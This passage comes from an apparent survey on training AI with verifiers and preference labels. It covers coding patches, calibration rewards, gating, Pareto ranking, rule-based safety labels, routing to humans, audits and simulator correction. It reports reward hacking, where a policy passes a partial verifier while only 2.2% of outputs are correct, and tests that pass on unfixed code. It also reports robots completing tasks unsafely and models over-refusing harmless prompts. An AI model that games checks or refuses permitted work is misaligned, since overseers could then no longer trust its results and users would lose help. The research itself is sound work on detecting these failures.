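The 68% baseline also gives reason to doubt the human label, because these experts rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted. The disagreement was mostly about finishing touches, since they rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. If two patches differ only in such details, a maintainer's label would be unreliable and a test suite would not produce one.

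Merge records from real projects are even noisier. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 rejected fixes by AI agents and found that the most common reason was lost relevance. In 17.3% of cases, the pull request had been inactive for a long time. A script that treated every unmerged patch as bad would produce preference labels that partly reflect maintainers' backlogs rather than the quality of the patches.

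Maintainers also let through faults that a program could catch. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow code, found no association between whether a fix had a test and whether maintainers merged it. In most of the merged fixes that had tests, the tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they gave no evidence that the fix worked. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers merged 73.5% of the agents' changes, and many of those introduced new warnings from Pylint, a program that flags style problems and likely errors. Either the maintainers missed the warnings or they didn't care about them. If they didn't care, a script that penalised every warning would enforce a standard that the maintainers don't hold.

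### Newer models

The closest thing to a replication with newer models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Lu, Pan and colleagues (*Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026) worked with maintainers of 36 open-source projects to write 150 tasks, each with a list of requirements for a mergeable patch. A patch that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and other patches earn points for the requirements they meet. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

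Scores have risen quickly since. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*, a third-party leaderboard, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6 on the hardest 100 tasks in October. This score is only loosely comparable with earlier ones because of a rule change in version 1.1, which gives zero to runs flagged for unfair use of the internet, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Snorkel AI reports that leading models still fall short of senior-level "correctness and taste" on more than 65% of the tasks in its own benchmark. Both benchmarks combine correctness and quality in one score, so neither shows how much of the remaining failure is due to poor quality. METR's design does, but the newest model it tested is now more than a year old.

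Reports from maintainers suggest that the problem persists in a different form. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, December 2026) describes reviewing for Apache DataFusion, a database project that had 500 open pull requests by mid-October. Lamb reports that a lot of AI-written code still works but addresses the wrong problem, meets a need no user has, or treats a symptom without fixing the cause. This is one maintainer's impression, and many of those submissions probably came from short prompts that nobody followed up.

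### Readability, calibration and variety

An answer checker does not score the reasoning a model writes before its answer, so that reasoning can easily drift. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained R1-Zero with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. *DeepSeek-R1* reported in 2025 that the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the next model, R1, the developers began training with a set of readable examples and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, which suggests that mixing languages may have helped the model a little. The developers accepted the lower performance because people could then read the output.

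Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. A pass/fail reward does not depend on stated confidence, so a model that labels every answer "certain" loses no reward. Training also favours guessing over declining to answer, because declining earns nothing, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average.

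Damani and colleagues addressed this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* in 2025 by having the model state a confidence $c$ and subtracting a penalty for being wrong about it:

$$R = v - (c - v)^2$$

where $v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the average reward is highest when $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$. A model with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 by saying so and 0.40 by claiming certainty. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model still gains by finding better answers. Damani and colleagues found that ordinary pass/fail training made calibration worse, and that the extra term improved it with little or no loss of accuracy. The verifier needed no new information, since the same correctness check supplies both parts of the reward.

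Variety is harder to protect. Suppose a policy gives one correct answer, A, 40% of the time, another, B, 20% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. The verifier scores A and B equally, but the basic policy-gradient update strengthens an answer in proportion to how often the policy already gives it, so A gains faster. In a simple policy with one adjustable weight for each kind of answer and no KL penalty, A has risen to 84% and B has fallen to 14% by the time wrong answers have fallen to 2%. With a KL penalty, the exact optimum would keep A only twice as common as B.

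This matters when someone samples many answers and keeps the best one. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues reported that models trained with RLVR did better than their base models on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when both had many attempts. The loss is irrelevant to a user who wants one correct sum, but someone asking for ten ideas may lose most of what they wanted.

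### Robots that complete the task unsafely

Goal predicates do not check how an object reached its final position. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much unsafe behavior this misses, using 97 simulated tasks. Each task can be completed safely or in a more direct but unsafe way, such as moving a coffee can while a bottle is leaning on it.

Four robot policies succeeded in 33.74% of runs but succeeded safely in only 9.84%, so about 71% of successes were unsafe. The designers built the tasks to elicit unsafe behavior, so this figure is a poor guide to how often policies succeed unsafely on ordinary tasks. The successes of better policies were not much safer. Cosmos3, which had the highest success rate, was safe in 29% of its successes, and GR00T, which had the lowest, was safe in 21%. Telling the policies about the specific hazard lowered overall success to 22.02% and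 safe success to 5.91%.

Whether more capable policies are safer depends on the tasks. On LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks, Huang and colleagues found that policies with higher success rates had fewer safety violations per opportunity (correlation −0.99). On RoboCasa365, a set of more complex kitchen tasks, policies with higher success rates tended to have more violations per opportunity (correlation +0.66), but this could easily be chance because only five policies were compared.

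Comparing successful and failed runs gives better evidence of what a success reward would favour. Failed runs had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successful ones, so rewarding success should usually favour the safer runs, as it favoured documentation in the earlier example. The exception was plating and serving food, where successful runs had about 0.10 violations per opportunity, compared with about 0.06 for all runs. Huang and colleagues conclude that these robots reached the goal through unsafe contact, which suggests a trade-off between success and safety in that task. But both studies compare existing policies, and neither isolates the effect of training on a success check.

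### Adding the missing quality as another check

If the verifier does not score readability, developers can add a check for it. Similar fixes worked for calibration and mixed languages. Safety in simulation is also easy to score. *SafeStage*'s automatic safety checks agreed closely with people who watched 240 runs, with a precision of 95.81% and a recall of 98.77%. Sometimes the extra check also helps the original task. Wan and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm beside a moving person, with a safety layer that stopped the arm before the person could enter its range. The arm also learned its task better, because collisions no longer cut its practice short.

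FrontierCode shows how far the reply can go for code. One of its checks runs the model's own tests on the original, broken code and requires them to fail. This would have exposed the uninformative tests in *Merged, Not Measured* that maintainers let through. Another check limits which files a patch may change and how many lines it may add. Like the limit on readability in the two-attribute example, such checks restrict how much of a quality can be lost in training, even if they don't reward having more of it.

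Each FrontierCode task took a maintainer more than 40 hours. At that rate, a training set the size of *Tulu 3*'s 30,000 prompts would take 1.2 million hours, or about 600 working years, although developers could reuse many rules within a project. FrontierCode also uses a language model to judge readability and style, which brings back the errors of learned graders. METR considers it an open question how well such judges can replace verifiable rewards on subjective tasks.

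Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to any score that omits at least one attribute, however many it includes. If the score covers both speed and readability, training may still take resources from an attribute it omits, such as security. Each added check helps, but even a long list doesn't guarantee that the remaining omissions are harmless.

### Qualities that nobody has written down

A developer can add a check only for a quality that someone can describe, and many can be described once somebody has seen them go wrong. Bavota (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, lists 87 types of quality problem drawn from code fixes, developers' conversations with AI tools and 20 interviews. But even a clearly described problem can be hard to check for automatically. Lamb complains about code that nobody needs, but a program could detect such code only if it had information about what a project's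 users need.

One FrontierCode task shows how specific this knowledge can be. It asks for a new function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The result on screen is identical, so the code passes any test of the program's current behaviour. But if someone later changes where warnings go, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer wrote a rule against this for one task after thinking about how that code might change, and there is no general rule for predicting which changes are likely.

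*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that maintainers usually flagged or closed low-quality AI submissions without explanation. The reasons they did give ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Roy (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 55.2% said reasoning through the critical cases themselves was enough to approve an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. They relied less on test coverage for the AI-written changes.

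*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this problem to writing a contract, since contract drafters and AI designers both have to turn a goal into terms that can be implemented. Preference labels were originally attractive because they avoid part of this work. A maintainer can choose the better of two patches without being able to state the rule behind the choice.

An unexplained preference may also be a prejudice, and "looks AI to me" could easily be one. In METR's blind review, maintainers didn't know who had written each patch, yet they accepted 68% of the human patches and only about 37% of the AI patches that had passed the same tests. Some of that difference reflects bugs, and the human patches had already been through review. But a dislike of AI authorship can't easily explain the difference, so at least some of the maintainers' objections were to the code itself.

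## Dividing the work between verifiers and people

A test suite can check thousands of patches overnight, but judging whether a project needs them takes a maintainer, who can review only a few an hour. Developers who use both have to decide which outputs people review, what people judge about them, and which verdict counts when a person and a program disagree.

### Gate, then prefer

In the simplest arrangement, every output that passes the verifier is preferred to every output that fails, and people, or a model of their preferences, rank only the outputs that pass.

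Suppose a model writes four programs and a reviewer rates their readability out of 10. The last column shows what happens if a developer instead counts a pass as 5 points and adds it to the readability rating.

| Program | Tests | Readability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | 8 | 13 |
| B | Pass | 3 | 8 |
| C | Fail | 9 | 9 |
| D | Fail | 2 | 2 |

The sum puts C above B, so DPO would train the model to prefer a readable but broken program over a clumsy working one. With a gate, A and B both beat C and D, and the reviewer only has to compare A with B. Making a pass worth more than 10 points would also keep C below B, but the reviewer would have to rate all four programs, and the script would still rank C above D although both are broken.

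If correctness is a matter of degree, developers can multiply scores instead. *What Broke & Why* scores correctness from 0 to 1 and multiplies the points for good behaviour by $f\,\sigma(f)$, where $f$ is the correctness score. A wrong answer gets none of those points, a half-right answer gets 31% of them and a right answer gets 73%. If the scores were added, the model could make up for lost correctness with behaviour points. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that multiplying is the same as a gate when the score is pass or fail. With continuous scores, hard cut-offs did worse than multiplying and led to responses that were too short.

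*H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) includes a small direct test of gating in mathematics. Wrong answers received no reward, while right answers received 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for the quality of their reasoning. The trained model solved 45.65% of the test problems, compared with 39.13% when the two scores were added instead. Without the gate, 34.2% of wrong responses received at least 3 out of 5 for reasoning. But the test set seems to have had only 46 problems, so the difference would be three problems, and a language model judged correctness as well as reasoning.

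Adding scores is more defensible when the rules are themselves preferences. *AutoRule* (2025) adds the share of rules a response satisfies to a reward model's score, so a response can break a rule and make up for it elsewhere. That may be fine for a rule about tone, but not for a requirement that code run.

Using the verifier as a gate also makes its false negatives do more harm, because a correct output that it rejects loses to everything that passes, even if a reviewer prefers it. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested rule-based checkers on 250 mathematics problems with awkward answers. One checker accepted only 10.1% of correct answers and another 68.4%.

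Their method, HERO, keeps the gate but uses a learned reward model to rank outputs within the passing and failing groups. With a range of 0.05, failed outputs score between −0.05 and 0.05 and passing ones between 0.95 and 1.05. The table shows average scores for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model after training on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers.

| Reward | Easily checked tests | Hard-to-check tests |
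|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker only | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

On a weaker 8-billion-parameter model, HERO beat the better of the two alternatives by only about two points on each kind of test. Ranking the failed outputs helped more than ranking the passing ones, probably because it gave higher rewards to some correct outputs that the verifier had rejected and provided a training signal when every output failed. But ranking is also risky when every output in a group fails, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales the tiny differences between their rewards back up to full size. The policy then learns from the reward model alone, without any protection from the gate.

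### Several verifiers at once

Developers often have several checks for each output, and scoring outputs by the number of checks they pass implies trade-offs between checks that nobody chose. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by ranking one output above another only if it is at least as good on every check and better on at least one. Economists call this condition Pareto dominance.

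| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| $y_2$ | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| $y_3$ | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Program $y_1$ dominates $y_3$ because it passes every test that $y_3$ passes and at least one more. Program $y_2$ passes a test that the others fail, so dominance doesn't determine where it ranks. Ranking by the number of tests passed would also put $y_1$ above $y_2$, and a reward given only for passing every test would score all three the same, because each fails at least one.

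The training method, POLPO, gives each output the same score as DPO does, $\beta$ times its log ratio. It then uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to whole rankings. Three complete rankings put $y_1$ above $y_3$, and their probabilities add up to

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_3}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the scores of the two programs. Training raises this probability. With one comparison, as here, the loss is identical to DPO's. With several, POLPO uses the probability that all of them hold in a single ranking. If $y_1$ also dominated a fourth program and all scores were equal, that probability would be 1/3, whereas treating the two comparisons as separate coin tosses would give 1/4.

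A toy task shows why the count of passes can mislead. The policy had to assemble a program that returns "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. Each input from 1 to 60 had its own check, and only 33 is a multiple of both. After 153,600 sampled programs, a policy rewarded for its share of passes satisfied 98.07% of the checks on average but had a 0.03% chance of getting 33 right, compared with 99.28% for POLPO.

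The gains were smaller on language models. The table shows the percentage of responses that passed every check. The last benchmark also requires the right mathematical answer.

| Benchmark | Reward for passing all | Reward for share passed | POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (code), 0.6B model | 41.5 | 42.5 | 44.7 |
| MBPP (code), 4B model | 66.5 | 66.6 | 67.9 |
| APPS (code) | 23.6 | 23.3 | 25.9 |
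| IFM5 (instructions) | 56.4 | 57.1 | 61.3 |
| MathIF (mathematics with instructions) | 22.6 | 30.7 | 33.8 |

The APPS result comes from a single training run. On IFM5, ordinary DPO with the same Pareto pairs reached 61.0, so nearly all of that gain came from the choice of pairs, which a labelling script could easily reproduce. But on MBPP, DPO with Pareto pairs did worse than either simple reward. POLPO itself adds almost no overhead to training.

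POLPO learns nothing from a group in which no output dominates another, and dominance becomes rare as checks multiply. If two outputs each had an independent 50% chance of passing each check, one would dominate the other in 59% of cases with three checks, 11% with ten and 0.6% with twenty. Real checks overlap, so dominance should decline more slowly. The pairs that remain unordered involve a trade-off, which makes them good candidates for human judgment.

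### People write the rules, a program applies them

People can also settle trade-offs in advance. In October 2026, Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, applied this to a difficult kind of label, whether a chatbot should answer or refuse a sensitive request. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, assigns each prompt one of ten topics and answers five yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it asks for step-by-step instructions.
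2. The same model answers four questions about each response, such as whether it is mainly a refusal.
3. Eight hand-written rules turn these answers into a verdict. Refusing to explain a method on a sensitive topic, for example, is a "justified refusal".
4. A fixed ranking orders the verdicts: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal, harmful compliance. The response with the higher verdict wins.

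Lyu and Rahmani checked the rules with Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. They found that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same case. No rule applies to 476 of the 5,120 combinations that the topics and questions allow, so the rules give them no label.

Under the published rules, 384 of the uncovered combinations involve a topic, such as gambling, that is close to a sensitive one but fits no listed category. The other 92 involve a plain question on a sensitive topic, with no request for a method and no educational, historical or fictional framing. People often ask such questions, so these 92 combinations may matter more than their number suggests.

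Six people answered the questions about prompts for 200 examples. The table compares the model's answers with the most common human answer, leaving out ties and prompts the model failed to classify.

| Question about the prompt | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Topic | 78.6% |
| Educational or research framing | 78.5% |
| Historical framing | 96.9% |
| Fictional framing | 100% |
| Asks for a specific method | 93.7% |
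| Asks for step-by-step instructions | 76.4% |

The topic figure is probably too low, because the human raters had only four categories to choose from. The errors about step-by-step instructions are more worrying because all 43 were false alarms, and on a sensitive topic a false alarm can make the rules treat a refusal as justified and a useful answer as harmful. The model also failed to classify eight prompts, all among the 22 about self-harm that the dataset marked as harmful. It wrote a refusal or a supportive message instead of filling in the form.

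These figures cover only the questions about prompts. Nobody compared the model's answers about responses, or the final preference labels, with human judgment. The solver checks only that the rules are consistent, so it can't replace that comparison.

The rules and the ranking depend on human judgment, and reading the prompts and responses depends on Llama's. Strictly speaking, only the last two steps are a verifier. The rules are also crude, because they count any substantive answer to a request for a method on a sensitive topic as harmful, even if it describes a safe alternative. But someone who disputes a label can find the rule or Llama's answer behind it, change it and recompute every label without running Llama again.

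Lyu and Rahmani also asked the same language model to judge the responses directly. Its labels differed from the rules' labels on 93 of 443 pairs. A model trained on the rules' labels refused 40.5% of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, compared with 45.6% for a model trained on the direct judgments, and the two refused toxic prompts about equally often. This modestly favours the rules, although the rule-based system itself selected the pairs. The result is also weak evidence about the quality of the answers, because most answers to the harmless prompts reached the length limit.

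### Sending doubtful pairs to people

When no rule settles a pair, developers can drop it or pay someone to judge it. The gap between the verifier's two scores is an obvious guide to which pairs are worth paying for. Suppose the true gaps and the errors in measuring them follow bell curves of equal width. The verifier then mislabels 25% of all pairs, but 45% of the fifth with the smallest measured gaps.

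Suppose also that people label 67% of pairs correctly, about as well as the lawyers did. Sending them the closest fifth of pairs lowers the overall error rate from 25% to about 23%, while sending them a random fifth raises it to about 27%, because the verifier is more accurate than people on average. The benefit may be smaller in practice, since people also find close pairs harder.

Experiments support choosing carefully which problems to label and which answers to recheck. Gupta and Joshi report a study of majority-vote training in which correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not if they chose them at random. In the study that raised a model's score by correcting an answer checker's false negatives, a small language model rechecked only the rejected answers, which lengthened each training step by 6%.

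Routing also works between people and learned judges. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues built a router that sends each pair either to people or to a language model, and they report that this improved the labels. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* routes only between models, sending the cases a reward model is uncertain about to a language model that takes more compute to run.

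A small gap is a poor warning of systematic errors, because a policy that games a verifier gets high scores. Pass/fail verifiers don't produce a gap. Disagreement between two different verifiers is a better signal in both cases. For example, most of the objects that fell over in MuJoCo stayed upright in Isaac Gym, and those are the objects most worth printing. But the verifiers need to make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language-model judges were worth only about two independent votes.

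### Auditing a random sample

The pairs that people judge after routing are unusually hard, so they can't be used to estimate how often the verifier is wrong overall. People have to check a random sample for that. If a share $q$ of the accepted outputs is bad, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains no bad outputs is $(1-q)^n$. This chance is 4.9% when $q$ is 1% and $n$ is 300, and 4.6% when $q$ is 5% and $n$ is 60. So if people find no errors in 300 randomly chosen accepted outputs, the share of false positives among all accepted outputs is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If they find none in 60, the limit is about 5%. One error in 300 raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%. The harm an error could do should determine how low the limit must be, as with simulations of medical devices.

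J uses the share of bad outputs that the verifier accepts, which differs from the share of accepted outputs that are bad. Suppose a capable model produces 1,000 outputs, the verifier accepts 950, and 1% of those (9.5) are bad. If all 50 rejected outputs are bad too, the verifier has accepted 9.5 of 59.5 bad outputs, or 16%. To estimate J, developers also need a random sample of rejected outputs.

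The calculation assumes that the auditors catch every bad output. If they missed as large a share as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, finding no bad outputs in a sample of 300 would put the limit at about 2.5%, and they would need to check about 760 outputs and find none bad to reach 1%. At 10.8 minutes each, the time those programmers spent on the tasks they got right, 300 checks would take 54 hours.

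An audit describes the outputs of one policy at one time. A trick that is too rare for an audit of 300 outputs to catch at the start of training can become common later. Once 5% of accepted outputs use it, an audit of 60 has a 95% chance of finding it. Five audits of 60 spread over a training run are therefore often more useful than a single audit of 300 at the start.

Audits can also be part of training. To test their correction, Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits, using a verifier that checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After ordinary training, 99.4% of outputs passed the verifier but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted output was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter were.

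The auditor in this experiment never made a mistake, and a quarter of all accepted outputs is a lot for people to check. If a run sampled 400,000 answers and accepted half, checking 50,000 of them would take 1,600 hours at the lawyers' pace.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

For a simulated robot, the equivalent of an audit is a trial on the real one. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. Their method, SureSim, repeats each real trial in simulation, measures the average difference and adds it to the simulated average:

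$$\text{corrected score} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i}_{\text{all simulated trials}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{paired trials}}$$

Here $f_i$ is the simulated score for trial $i$, $Y_i$ is the real score, $n$ is the number of paired trials and $N$ is the number of extra simulations. Suppose the robot averages 0.68 in the extra simulations, and on 60 paired trials it averages 0.65 in simulation and 0.55 in reality. Simulation overstates the score by 0.10 on the paired trials, so the corrected score is 0.68 − 0.10 = 0.58.

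Extra simulations narrow the uncertainty only if the differences $Y_i - f_i$ vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores are equally spread out, their correlation must be above 0.5. Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items.

| Policy and setting | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
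| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General policy, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

The last two rows use the same policy and simulator. Leaving out the one difficult starting position removed most of the variation that the simulator could predict. The guarantee also assumes that the real and simulated objects come from the same population. In this test the extra simulated objects came from a separate library, so the assumption held only approximately.

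SureSim corrects an average score, and adding the same correction to every run's score doesn't change any preference labels. Developers can use SureSim to decide which of two policies is better, or to measure how much a simulator overrates one kind of run. To correct labels, they would need a separate correction for each kind of run, such as pushing and lifting, and real trials of each. Wan and colleagues add that developers would have to recompute the correction after retraining the policy, since Badithela and colleagues tested only fixed policies.

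The same formula works with a person in place of the real robot. A test suite could score 10,000 programs, and a reviewer could judge 200 of them. The average difference between their scores on those 200 would correct the suite's pass rate. Other researchers have used this approach to classify galaxies, combining a few human labels with many from a vision model.

### What to report about a verifier

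Gupta and Joshi end their survey with a protocol for studies that train on a verifier's scores. Its main items are:

- the verifier's version and settings, including how it extracts answers
- false-positive and false-negative rates, or J with a margin of error, measured on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training
- whether the errors are random or follow a pattern, and how many outputs the verifier could not read
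- for model-based verifiers, the results of deliberate attempts to fool them
- an independent measure of correctness alongside the training reward, for the final version of the model as well as the best one
- success over many attempts as well as one, to show whether the model has lost solutions it used to find
- results for random rewards and format-only rewards, on problems newer than the model
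- results for more than one family of models, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model
- an audit of the answer key, and the verdicts themselves

Wan and colleagues would add the number of human labels behind each error rate and how often two annotators agree. They also propose measuring how much of an improvement is real by dividing the gain on verifiers held out of training by the gain on the training verifier. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 80% on the training verifier and from 50% to 59% on the held-out verifiers, the ratio is 0.3. They also want both gains reported, because the ratio is unstable when the training gain is small.

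Neither list covers the steps between a score and a preference label. Developers who publish labels should also report the minimum score margin, the share of prompts that produced no pair, which pairs they had people judge, and how they chose those pairs. They should also report how often the model succeeded on the prompts, because the same pass/fail verifier orders far fewer pairs correctly when good outputs are rare.
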